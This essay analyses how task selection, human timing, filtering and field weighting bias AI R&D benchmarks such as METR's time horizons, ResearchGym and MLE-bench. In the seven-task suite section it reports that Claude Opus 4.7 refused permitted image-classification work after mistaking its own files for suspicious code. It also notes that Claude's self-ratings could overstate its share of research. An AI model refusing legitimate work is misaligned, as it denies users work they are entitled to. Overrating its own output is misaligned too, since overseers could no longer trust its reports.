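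Something similar could happen even if METR assigned people to tasks at random. On an easy task nearly everyone succeeds, so the average includes slow workers as well as fast ones. On a very hard task perhaps only the best person finishes, and that person's time becomes the task's length. Including failed attempts helps, but it can't fully correct for deliberately assigning the strongest people to the hardest work.

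The bias could also change the slope of only part of the trend. If METR used stronger people only for tasks longer than eight hours, horizons would be accurate up to eight hours and too short beyond that, so recent progress would look slower than it was. Witkin's complaint about hourly pay and unfamiliar work suggests an error in the opposite direction, if those factors affect long tasks most. Nobody outside METR can currently say which effect is larger.

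METR could test for the bias if the same people had attempted both short and long tasks. An analyst could then estimate each person's speed separately from each task's length, much as item-response theory separates students' ability from the difficulty of the questions. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to run such a test. The test would still be of little use for the longest tasks, because most of them have no timings to correct.

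### The second suite and the 3.6-month doubling time

By early 2026 the strongest models were completing most of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, and the confidence intervals for new models had become very wide. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's results with a second, harder set of tasks, some of which require judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

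These results depend heavily on estimates of how long the new tasks take. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than those in the original suite. No task in Time Horizon 1.1 is longer than 30 hours, so its timings cannot confirm a horizon of 40 hours. With enough tasks, random errors in the new estimates will partly cancel out, but errors shared across the estimates will not. For example, experts may routinely forget how quickly a good engineer can solve a familiar problem.

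If the longest tasks really take half as long as METR estimated, and its other estimates are right, the newest horizon would fall from 40 hours to 20, which removes one doubling. Three years at 3.6 months per doubling would then contain nine doublings instead of ten, raising the doubling time to 4.0 months. The past year alone would contain 2.3 doublings instead of 3.3, raising the doubling time to 5.1 months. This error would therefore hardly affect the long-run trend, but it could account for much of an apparent acceleration in the latest year.

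Overestimating how long tasks take people could also change how surprising recent progress looks. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure on software tasks by the end of the year. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, and the 80th percentile was about 40 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By March, when METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative. A measured horizon of one 40-hour working week would be at about the 80th percentile of the forecast. If the longest tasks take half as long as METR thinks, the corrected horizon would be 20 hours, slightly below the median.

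If the human working times for all the longest tasks were overestimated by a factor of two, this would have much less effect on the comparison between GPT-6 Astra and another model with a similar horizon, because both horizons would fall together. The ranking of models is more likely to depend on which long tasks METR included, as it did when the RE-Bench tasks raised the horizon of Opus 4.6.

METR could check its estimates by timing people on more of the long tasks, but this would be expensive. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of skilled work, even if everyone succeeds. The 2,529 hours that people spent on the entire original suite would be enough for only 15 such tasks.

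## Removing tasks that are too easy or too hard

A task that every contestant passes, or that every contestant fails, costs money to run but does not distinguish between them. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, put the median cost of running one agent on a collection of general agent benchmarks at about $800 in model fees. Curators who drop the tasks they expect to be uninformative can save much of that money or spend it on repeated runs.

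Nguyen and Fithian applied item-response theory, a statistical method used for exams, to METR's tasks. In this theory, the information a task gives about an agent's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of passing. The information is highest when p is 50%, at nearly three times its value at 90% and about 25 times its value at 99%. But a task that gives little information about two models may still show a lot about how they compare with people.

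### A filter that puts AI ahead of people

Suppose a suite has 100 tasks. Models A and B both solve the same 40 and both fail another 40. Of the remaining 20, A solves 15 and B solves the other 5. Human experts solve 38 of the 40 tasks that both models solve, 30 of the 40 that both fail, and 10 of the remaining 20.

| Tasks kept | Human experts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 78% | 55% | 45% |
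| 60, without those both models solve | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| 60, without those neither model solves | 80% | 92% | 75% |
| Only the 20 that separate the models | 50% | 75% | 25% |

If a curator keeps only the 20 tasks that only one of the two models solves, A outscores human experts, even though the experts lead by 23 points on the full suite. Dropping the 40 tasks that neither model solves removes the experts' whole advantage over A, because they solve 30 of those tasks, while A solves seven more than they do on the other 60.

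The order of the two models is the same in every row because they tie on every task that the curator drops. A always solves ten more tasks than B, but its lead grows from 10 percentage points to 50. A curator who only wants to rank these two models can safely drop all 80 tasks. But a third model might solve some of the 40 tasks that A and B both fail, and its score on the shorter suite wouldn't include them.

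Dropping only the easy tasks instead makes AI look worse compared with experts. Model A then scores 25% and the experts 67%, although Model A solves more than half of the original suite. A curator who keeps removing the tasks that models have learned to do can make AI look far behind people for years.

### Filtering by human judgment

Garikaparthi and colleagues chose five papers for ResearchGym by hand from the 90 that passed their automatic filters, relying mostly on their own judgment. In the five resulting tasks, agents have to teach an image classifier new categories without losing the old ones, split materials-science text into useful units, adapt an image-text search system to unfamiliar queries, explain the predictions a model makes from time series, and improve the stored experience that a reinforcement learning system trains on.

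The practical requirements excluded a lot of research. Garikaparthi and colleagues rejected a paper on adapting models to new data because its speed and memory results were tied to one small device. They rejected another, on answering questions from retrieved documents, because its models needed too much GPU memory and compressing them would have changed the older methods' scores. They also rejected papers on 3D object detection and on spotting AI-generated images because the datasets were huge and required permission to use, and they ruled out projects that needed days of training or heavy use of paid models. With theory and surveys also excluded, ResearchGym provides little information about training large models or making them run faster on particular hardware, both major parts of the work at an AI company.

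ResearchGym's curators also dropped some papers whose new method beat the previous best by only a point or two, because such results are ambiguous, but they kept an image-classifier task with a gap that small. The paper's method scored 88.0% and the best older method 86.8%. An agent that ran the older method would get 0.99 on ResearchGym's scale, where 1.0 means matching the paper. The best of three runs by the main test agent, which used GPT-5, got 0.94, which is worse than a method already in the starting folder, even though it sounds close to expert level.

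Across all five tasks, the GPT-5 agent beat the best supplied method in only one of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. That run, on explaining time series, also beat the paper's method on one of the two main measures (0.589 against 0.463) but fell short on the other. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so we can infer little about current agents from these results.

Garikaparthi and colleagues looked for tasks with room for new ideas, but the tasks were hard for the agent mainly because it could not carry out a long experiment reliably. Even when they told the agent the central idea of the missing method, it did not beat the supplied methods on any task. In the reinforcement learning task, the agent understood the idea and planned to use it, but its program never produced any of the artificial experience the method needs.

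### Difficulty grades in MLE-bench

Chan and colleagues graded MLE-bench's 75 competitions by difficulty instead of dropping any. Based on their estimates of how many hours an engineer would need, they rated 22 as easier (Lite), 38 as medium and 15 as high difficulty. Readers can see how the results would have differed if the benchmark had included only one grade. The table gives the share of attempts that won a medal for four of the agents that *ScienceFlow* lists.

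| Agent and model | Lite | Medium | High | All 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceFlow, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80.3% | 74.6% | 44.4% | 70.2% |
| MLEvolve, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.3% | 64.0% | 46.7% | 65.3% |
| AIBuildAI, Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 61.4% | 46.7% | 63.1% |
| PiEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro | 80.3% | 58.8% | 40.0% | 61.3% |

Six of the ten systems in the full list have the same score, 80.3%, on the easy (Lite) contests, so these contests hardly separate the leading agents. The medium contests separate them best, and ScienceFlow's overall lead comes entirely from them. On the high-difficulty contests, MLEvolve and AIBuildAI are ahead of ScienceFlow, but only by 21 medals to 20 in 45 attempts.

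Many developers run only Lite to save money. PiEvolve is ahead of AIBuildAI on Lite but behind it on the other two grades and overall, so a Lite-only comparison would reverse their ranking. Its lead on Lite is only two medals in 66 attempts, which could easily be luck.

The agents also had different hardware. ScienceFlow could use two GPUs. Its developers estimate that with one GPU it would have won medals in 63.6% of attempts, below MLEvolve's 65.3%. The grades describe difficulty for people, but agents also win fewer medals as the grade rises, so the engineers' hours are a reasonable guide to how hard these tasks are for AI, at least on average.

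### Keeping tasks on which people made progress

A curator can instead give each candidate task to several people and keep it only if at least one of them improves on the starting score. This removes tasks with broken instructions and tasks that nobody could do in the time allowed.

If a curator keeps only the tasks on which someone made progress, using the same attempts as the human baseline overstates how well people do. Suppose three people try each task and each has a 20% chance of making progress. At least one of them makes progress on 49% of the tasks (1 − 0.8³), and the curator keeps those. In the kept tasks, 41% of the recorded attempts made progress, because all the successes fall within 49% of the attempts. New participants would still make progress only 20% of the time. An agent that made progress on 30% of these tasks would therefore score below the recorded human baseline despite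 doing better than new participants would.

The curator can avoid this by using one group's results to choose the tasks and another group's to set the standard, but this roughly doubles the cost of the most expensive part of building the suite. METR's time-horizon suite, by contrast, keeps tasks that too few people finished.

### Dropping tasks that a chosen model solves

Running a model on each candidate task is much cheaper than recruiting people. A curator can run one strong model and drop the tasks it solves, which leaves room for future models to improve. The danger is that this model is then compared with others using only tasks it failed.

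Suppose models A and B each have a 90% chance of solving half the tasks and a 10% chance of solving the rest, so both average 50%. Their strengths are unrelated, so B is strong on about half of A's strong tasks and half of its weak ones. A curator starts with 100 tasks, runs A once on each and drops the ones it solves. On average, 5 of A's 50 strong tasks remain, along with 45 of its 50 weak ones. If A tries these 50 tasks again, it should solve 4.5 of the strong ones and 4.5 of the weak ones, for a score of 18%. B is still strong on about half of the remaining tasks, so it should still score 50%.

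After filtering, two equally good models are 32 points apart. If they had been good at the same tasks, both would have scored 18%, and the filter would have made the suite harder without favouring either. Real models usually fall between these cases, so the size of the bias depends on how much their failures overlap.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a less strict version of this filter for *OmniStepBench*, a general agent benchmark of 233 tasks from 22 older suites. They ran Qwen3.5-27B three times on each single-step task and dropped only the tasks it solved every time. Under that rule, A would score 27% and B 50% in the invented example. They then ranked Qwen3.5-27B among 42 models on the remaining tasks.

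The filter does not seem to have lowered Qwen3.5-27B's text scores much. The model scored 85.8% on the single-step text tasks, slightly above its successor, Qwen3.6-27B, at 84.9%. This is surprising, because it had failed every surviving single-step task at least once in three trials. Partial credit, luck or a different set-up in the filtering trials might explain the result. On single-step tasks with images, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55% and its successor scored 75%. Liu and colleagues did not publish scores for the dropped tasks, so readers cannot tell how much of that gap the filter caused.

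In OWE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra was in model A's position. Scores for Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on the rejected tasks would show how much the filter contributed to Fable's lead.

### Do model-based filters change rankings in practice?

The problem is older than AI agents. Phang, Chen and colleagues filtered four language datasets with each of 18 models in turn (*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, 2021). They trained many simple classifiers on the filtering model's internal representation of each text, removed the examples that most of the classifiers got right, and scored all 18 models on the rest.

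Filtering with a stronger model left a harder test for all models. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would get about a third right. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter. No model rose in the ranking when it was used as the filter, and all but the weakest, which were already near the bottom, dropped several places.

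Some of this reshuffling was noise. The models all scored within about ten points of each other, so a few lucky answers could move one several places. But noise would raise a model about as often as it lowered it, so the fact that the filtering model consistently fell is good evidence of bias. Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filters kept more examples on which human annotators had disagreed about the answer. Broken tasks cause a similar problem in research suites. If 5 of 100 candidate tasks are impossible because of a bug, every model fails them and any filter of this kind keeps them. If the filter keeps 20 tasks in total, a quarter of the suite is broken.

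In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) took 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges and tried to remove those that a model could answer from the options alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw each set of options eight times, in random orders and without the question, and Ovcharov dropped the items it got right at least five times. With the question hidden, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 items, which is below chance, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. The filter had left in many items that a stronger model could answer without seeing the question.

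Ovcharov also scored the models with the questions visible, which is closer to an ordinary ranking. Haiku beat Amazon's Nova Pro by 80.5% to 73.9% on a sample of the dropped items, but trailed it by 57.5% to 58.0% on a sample of the kept ones. Filtering with Haiku therefore seems to have erased Haiku's lead, but the samples had only 200 and 400 items, so chance could account for the change.

Filtering with a group of models is safer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, started with 2,665 questions about everyday life in Taiwan and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. To check for bias, they repeated the selection with six models and scored the seventh on the selected questions. The six models with published figures ranked in the same order as on all 2,665 questions, except that two models less than a point apart swapped places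 and were then separated by 0.2 points.

Their figures also show how much a model's score falls when it joins the group used to select questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 52.9% on the 1,505 questions that would have been selected using only the other six models. Adding Llama to the group brought in 191 questions that it alone had got wrong, which lowered its score to 46.9%. Mistral Large, the strongest model, brought in only 17 such questions and lost 0.8 points. The drop was largest for the model with the most failures that no other model shared, but even that six-point drop is much smaller than the 32-point drop in the invented example.

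Ndzomga's study is the closest to AI R&D because it used eight agent benchmarks, including one on reproducing the results of published papers. Ndzomga selected tasks using some agents' past results, then used rank correlation to test whether those tasks ranked other agents in the same order as the full benchmark. A rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Tasks kept | Average rank correlation with the full benchmark |
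|---|---|
| Those that 30% to 70% of past attempts passed | 0.91 |
| The easiest | 0.89 |
| A random selection | 0.82 |
| The hardest | 0.64 |

Keeping only the middle band cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% on seven of the eight benchmarks. The method was unsuitable for the eighth, where only four of 65 tasks were in the band. These correlations are somewhat inflated because the kept tasks also count toward the full score. That applies to every row, so it can't explain why the hardest tasks did so much worse. They did worse because a few lucky passes decide the ranking when nearly every agent fails.

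This is a reason not to drop every task that the best current models can solve, because doing so leaves a suite much like the one in the bottom row of the table. A curator who wants to rank agents should keep tasks that only some of them pass, and choose those tasks using results from many agents. None of these studies tested people, so using the middle band could still reverse a comparison between AI and human experts, as using the 20 separating tasks did in the first example.

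### Claude Opus 4.6 at the ceiling

Even a well-chosen range of difficulty goes out of date. Huang and colleagues fixed their group of seven models on August 24, 2026, when those models scored between 46.9% and 74.6%. By October 14, their leaderboard had 108 models. Of these, 22 scored above that range, and the best scored 91.6%.

When models approach the highest achievable score on an ordinary test, their scores end up close together. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes this on MMLU, a broad exam for language models. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. Leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, and differences that small could be due to chance.

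Near the ceiling of METR's time-horizon suite, confidence intervals are wide. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours. To rule out a very long horizon, METR needs long tasks that the model mostly fails. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

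The model therefore failed too few tasks to show clearly where its ability ended. The longest task takes about 30 hours, so the upper limit of 66 hours depends on extending the fitted curve past every task in the suite. The lower limit is firmer because METR has many shorter tasks. The estimate is 2.3 times the lower limit, while the upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

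The previous leader, GPT-5.2, had an estimate of roughly six hours, which is about half the estimate for Opus 4.6 but still inside its interval. Lee concludes that Opus 4.6 is better but that nobody can say by how much, so the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might have been due to chance. METR's November results with harder tasks make chance a less likely explanation, even though the human times are uncertain.

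Agents are also hard to tell apart when a suite's tasks are too hard. In ResearchGym, the GPT-5 agent beat the supplied methods in one of 15 runs. Suppose that is its true success rate, and that another agent is twice as likely to succeed. In 15 runs each, the weaker agent would have no successes 36% of the time, and the stronger one 12% of the time. Counting successes could therefore easily rank them in the wrong order. ResearchGym's normalized score separates agents better because it gives credit for getting close.

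### Replacing old tasks

Adding harder tasks makes it possible to tell strong models apart again, but it also makes progress harder to follow over time. When MMLU stopped separating the leading models, researchers created a harder exam, Humanity's Last Exam. The best model at its release in early 2025 scored 13.4%, while models were scoring about 90% on MMLU. Someone who switched from MMLU to the new exam would have seen a sharp drop in the top score, even though models were still improving. By April 2026, the best score on the new exam was 44.7%.

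Curators can link scores from two versions of a suite by running the same models on both. This works only for models whose scores are not close to zero or the maximum on either version. If a model solves some old tasks but fails every new one, its scores show that the new version is harder, but not how much harder. METR avoids this problem by measuring every task in human hours, but its January revision showed that new tasks can still change the trend.

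METR pays at least $50 an hour to the people it times, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part.

Publishing every agent's result on every task makes replacing tasks less disruptive. Huang and colleagues release the difficulty of each question and the date of their selection, so others can choose a new set without writing new questions. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark occasionally and choosing the tasks again if the rank correlation falls below 0.75. There is more reason to do this after a sudden jump in ability, because a new model may pass nearly all the tasks that used to be moderately difficult.

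## The mix of research fields and kinds of work

A suite's overall score is a weighted sum of its scores in each field. With only two fields, vision and reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error), it is

S = w × (vision score) + (1 − w) × (reinforcement learning score),

where w is the weight of vision. Few curators choose w directly. If every task counts equally, w is the share of tasks that involve vision.

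Suppose agent A scores 0.60 on vision tasks and 0.20 on reinforcement learning tasks, while agent B scores 0.45 and 0.40. If w is the share of vision tasks in the suite, A's average score exceeds B's by 0.15w − 0.20(1 − w), which is positive only if w is more than 0.20/0.35, or about 57%. The agents tie on a suite of four vision tasks and three reinforcement learning tasks. Replacing one reinforcement learning task with a vision task puts A ahead by 0.05, and the opposite swap puts B ahead by 0.05.

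If human experts score 0.50 in both fields, B can't beat them under any weighting, but A beats them once vision has more than 75% of the weight. When vision has between 57% and 75% of the weight, A scores higher than B but lower than the experts.

### What makes a field easy or hard for agents

When time is short, an agent benefits from finding out quickly whether an idea worked. Kampa and colleagues report that in 1GC-7RC, Claude Opus 4.7 launched an average of 16 training scripts in the 40 minutes it had to forecast the temperatures of electricity transformers, but only four in the two hours it had for image classification. It therefore had to choose good ideas for image classification with little evidence, whereas in forecasting it had enough runs to recover from some bad guesses.

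Feedback is often even faster in systems work, such as speeding up a program, because an agent can time the new version in minutes and check that its output is the same. In reinforcement learning, a system may have to train for hours before its score shows whether a change helped.

Fields also differ in how much scores vary by chance from run to run. Suppose two versions of a method differ by 2 points, and each version's scores have a standard deviation of σ points between runs. For the difference to be twice its standard error, an agent needs about 2σ² runs of each version. If σ is 1, two runs of each are enough, which takes 40 minutes at ten minutes a run. If σ is 5, the agent needs 50 runs of each, which takes nearly 17 hours. Reinforcement learning tends to be noisy because the system's own behaviour determines what data it learns from, so a small early difference can grow.

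Some fields have well-known recipes that a language model has probably read many times. Kampa and colleagues suggest this is why agents do well at classifying text and images and less well at graph learning, which covers data such as molecules. Their evidence is thin. The four Anthropic and OpenAI agents all beat the published figure for text classification, and none came close to the published figure for molecules. But the molecule figure comes from a combination of models with about 993 million parameters, roughly 30,000 times the size of the starting model.

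Computing needs limit which fields a curator can include. Training a competitive model to label every pixel of a photograph takes far longer than the 80 minutes that 1GC-7RC allows. Kampa and colleagues therefore supplied two partly trained networks for that task and banned them in the other tasks. A suite that runs on one processor can't include much research on training or serving very large models.

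### Seven tasks on one graphics card

In April 2026, Kampa and colleagues tested seven agents, running each one five times on each task, for a total of 245 runs. Three were Anthropic models in Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7), one was GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, and three ran in the open-source program OpenCode (Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6+). The last column of the table shows the average share of the time limit that GPT-5.5 used.

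| Task | Limit | Best average | Best single run | Method behind the best run | Time used by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting Shakespeare's text | 40 min | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Four language models blended, plus counts of character sequences | 62% |
| Image classification | 120 min | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Five image networks blended | 63% |
| Labelling each pixel | 80 min | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Predictions averaged over flipped copies of the image | 34% |
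| Molecules that inhibit HIV | 60 min | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | An unusual combination of known graph techniques | 51% |
| Forest types from tables | 40 min | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | A neural network blended with two older methods | 44% |
| Forecasting temperatures | 40 min | Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.6 | A simple model trained to reduce absolute instead of squared error | 38% |
| Sorting news articles | 40 min | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | A neural network blended with a classifier based on word counts | 59% |

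Opus 4.7 had the highest overall average improvement over the starting scores (0.302), followed by Sonnet 4.6 (0.293), GPT-5.5 (0.287) and Opus 4.6 (0.281). The three OpenCode agents averaged between 0.188 and 0.233.

The seven tasks have equal weight, but image classification supplied 48% of Opus 4.7's total improvement and temperature forecasting supplied 1%. Without the two vision tasks, GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.7 by 0.177 to 0.176, and Sonnet 4.6 falls from second place to fourth. GPT-5.5's lead is very fragile, because Opus 4.7 moves back into first place if vision has more than about 2% of the weight. Opus 4.7's lead on all seven tasks is also uncertain, since it is only about 1.2 times its standard error, judging by the variation between runs.

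Kampa and colleagues' decision to leave failed runs out of the averages has a larger effect on which model comes first. Sonnet 4.6 failed two runs on the Shakespeare task and Opus 4.6 failed one, because they saved their models in a form that the scoring script couldn't load. Opus 4.7 failed a run on image classification because it refused to do the work. In early trials it had sometimes mistaken its own files for suspicious code that needed a security check, and an instruction added to prevent this did not always work. If each failed run counts as no improvement, GPT-5.5, which had no failures, leads Opus 4.7 by 0.287 to 0.273. The single refusal lowers Opus 4.7's average so much because image classification influences the average more than any other task.

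Four of the seven tasks have a different winner if the curator counts each agent's best run instead of its average. GPT-5.5 takes two tasks from Opus 4.7 and loses one to Opus 4.6. Overall, it rises from third place to a tie with Opus 4.7 at 0.325.

According to Kampa and colleagues, a single training detail decided the result in each of five of the seven tasks, all except the Shakespeare text and image classification. In the pixel-labelling task, Sonnet 4.6 put the averaging over flipped images inside the model itself, which improved the score without any change to the locked scoring script. Kimi K2.6 won the forecasting task with the same simple type of model it had started from. Kampa and colleagues write that a different agent found each trick, but they credit GPT-5.5 with two, the blends for forest types and news articles.

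When one trick decides a task, the result is weak evidence of how well an agent does across the whole field. Sonnet 4.6 won at labelling pixels, while Opus 4.7 had the better average at classifying images. If a benchmark had room for only one vision task, the curator's choice between these would have determined which model ranked as the best "vision agent".

Running more training scripts did not by itself improve results. Qwen 3.6+ launched as many as 36 in one run on the molecule task, all variations on the same design, and finished last overall. Opus 4.7 ran fewer scripts but tried more kinds of model. GPT-5.5 typically trained two to four small models at once, blended them, then stopped with about half its time unused. Kampa and colleagues think it was saving tokens. The other agents usually worked until the limit, so GPT-5.5 might have ranked higher if the curators had prompted it to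 continue.

All seven tasks are supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Kampa and colleagues list reinforcement learning, audio and speech, image generation and tasks that combine several types of data as possible additions. The suite also has no systems tasks and no work on post-training language models, so its ranking of agents is a poor guide to which would be most useful at a leading AI company.

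### How many tasks stand behind a field score

Other suites give even less evidence for each field. ResearchGym has one task in each of its five fields. PaperBench has fewer than two papers per topic, and AiScientist's scores varied widely between papers. MLE-bench has an average of five contests for each of its 15 problem types.

Suppose an agent's scores on tasks in the same field have a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of its field score is then 15 points with one task, 6.7 with five, and 3 with 25. Comparing two agents on the same tasks requires fewer tasks, because a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Even so, a field score from one or two tasks is best treated as a result about those tasks only.

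### Time horizons in different fields

In a July 2025 comparison of fields, METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. The models it tested are now old, but a gap of that size shows how much a single headline horizon depends on the kinds of task in the suite.

Suppose a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is four hours on software tasks and 64 times shorter (3 minutes 45 seconds) on computer-use tasks. Suppose also that its success rate falls with task length at the same moderate pace in both fields (β = 0.6 in METR's formula). Its horizon on a mix of the two is then about 1 hour 57 minutes if a quarter of the tasks at every length are computer-use tasks, and 30 minutes if half are.

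A horizon is only meaningful in fields where tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. On SWE-Lancer's paid software jobs, price did not predict a model's success. If human time also fails to predict success on these jobs, β is close to zero and the horizon, 2^(α/β) minutes, can take almost any value. With β = 0.01, raising α from −0.1 to 0.1 increases the success rate on one-hour tasks from about 46% to about 51%, but lengthens the horizon from less than a tenth of a second to 17 hours. For such a field, a curator should report the plain success rate.

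### Could a few topics move METR's headline result?

*How to game the METR plot*, a post from late 2025, argues that a developer could lengthen a model's time horizon, intentionally or not, by training it on cybersecurity contests and machine learning engineering, without improving it at anything else. The leading models of that year had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. METR had published descriptions of its tasks, and most of those of about that length were on these two subjects. The post notes that developers already have commercial reasons to work on both, and it doesn't accuse any company of doing so to look good on METR's chart.

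The post also says that solving even one or two more of these tasks would significantly lengthen a model's horizon. A rough check is to assume that the curve of success against task length keeps its shape as it shifts toward longer tasks. If it shifts by one doubling, the model passes about as many extra tasks as the suite has in one doubling of length. The range from one to four hours covers two doublings, with about seven tasks in each. One extra task is therefore worth a seventh of a doubling, or a 10% longer horizon. Two extra tasks lengthen it by 22%, and six by 81%.

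Overall accuracy gives a similar estimate. According to a comment on the post, o3 passed 66% of the tasks in the original suite and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 75%, a difference of about 15 tasks out of 170. Opus 4.5's horizon was about three times as long, so each additional task passed corresponds, on average, to a horizon roughly 8% longer.

A gain of 10% or 20% is small compared with METR's confidence intervals, so the claim about one or two tasks is overstated. The claim about topics is better supported. On the original suite, GPT-5's horizon was about one and a half times o3's, a gap equivalent to about four tasks, and one subject could easily supply that many. The long-run trend is much less sensitive to the choice of tasks. From the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, horizons on the original suite doubled 5.7 times, and six extra tasks would account for only about 15% of those doublings.

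The post gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a possible example. The model passed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but none of those lasting two to four. The suite had only six tasks in the longer range, most of them cybersecurity contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model in that subject. This explanation is a guess, since a model with a 30% chance of passing each of six tasks would fail all of them 12% of the time, whatever their subject. Claude Opus 4.6 provides better evidence, because its long time horizon seems to have depended heavily on a few similar RE-Bench tasks.

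The post's author also suspected that METR's choice of curve produced the exponential trend. After a METR employee replied with a different curve that gave much the same trend, the post's author leaned toward thinking that the curve didn't matter, but still saw the overlap between METR's topics and developers' priorities as the riskier problem. One of the original paper's authors agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the main reasons people overrate time horizons.

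### OpenAI's success rates by kind of work

The kind of work can matter as much as the field. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed researchers who thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. OpenAI's records from two years later show wide differences even within engineering.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents succeeded without human help. Between August 1 and October 18, they succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% across all tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% across those that would take four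 to eight hours. The 54-point gap between monitoring training runs and writing serving code is more than twice as large as either of these seven-month gains.

These figures come from OpenAI's November follow-up on research acceleration. OpenAI's September report relied on an AI classifier's judgments, and its chart of success rates left out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" meant everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison, so some details may differ.

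Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, so a change in their choices can look like progress. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring and serving tasks, and agents always succeed at 79% of the former and 25% of the latter. If monitoring grows from 10% to 50% of the delegated work, overall success rises from 30% to 52% although the agents are no better. Overall success can also fall as agents improve, if researchers respond by giving them harder work. OpenAI warned that its figures don't separate the two effects. Running a fixed set of tasks for each kind of work every few months would separate them.

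The success rate also depends heavily on whether tasks completed with human help count as successes. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. Counting these as successes would more than double the success rate for tasks of that length.

Agents' ideas seem to have improved less than their engineering. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff still criticised agents' research judgment in interviews. Staff credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra. The divide that Owen's interviewees described still exists, though it may be narrowing.

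### Choosing the weights

To justify its weights, a suite needs a description of what AI research involves. Economists who study automation use O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations. The entry closest to AI researcher lists 15 tasks, which Epoch AI considers far too vague to be useful. Epoch's proposed inventory divides the work into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. "Running", for example, has separate entries for monitoring training runs, keeping large groups of processors working and keeping the service to users reliable.

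Epoch rates how far AI has automated each task on a scale from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works from start to finish with little or no human involvement). It calls the ratings quite subjective and doesn't say how to weight the tasks.

Giving every listed task the same weight would be arbitrary. Epoch split tasks wherever it thought AI might automate the parts at very different times, and went into more detail on tasks that require research taste, because people disagree about those. Suppose a list has 60 tasks, six of which require taste. If its compilers split each of those six into three, the job stays the same, but taste tasks make up 18 of 72 and their weight rises from 10% to 25%.

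Weighting by human working time avoids this, because splitting a ten-hour task leaves ten hours in total. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures, and the first does something similar to estimate how much of Anthropic's research is done by AI. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad request under human supervision, which closely matches a 4 on Epoch's scale. Some of the ratings come from Claude itself, so any tendency to overrate its own work would raise the result.

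A curator who weights tasks by working time still has to decide which hours to count, because automation changes them. Suppose a team spends 80 hours writing code and 20 hours deciding what to try, and AI then cuts the coding to 8 hours by making it ten times faster. Deciding what to try rises from 20% of the team's time to 71%. An agent that scores 0.9 on coding and 0.1 on deciding gets 0.74 with the old hours as weights and 0.33 with the new ones. The old hours are suitable for measuring how much of the original job AI can do, but the new ones are better for finding out what would speed the team up next.

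Weighting each kind of work by how much agents are used for it would be worse. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch's categories and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens. If a benchmark used those shares as weights, an agent could be very bad at planning and lose almost no points. Planning also takes few words compared with code, so its share of tokens would probably understate its importance even if agents did all of it.

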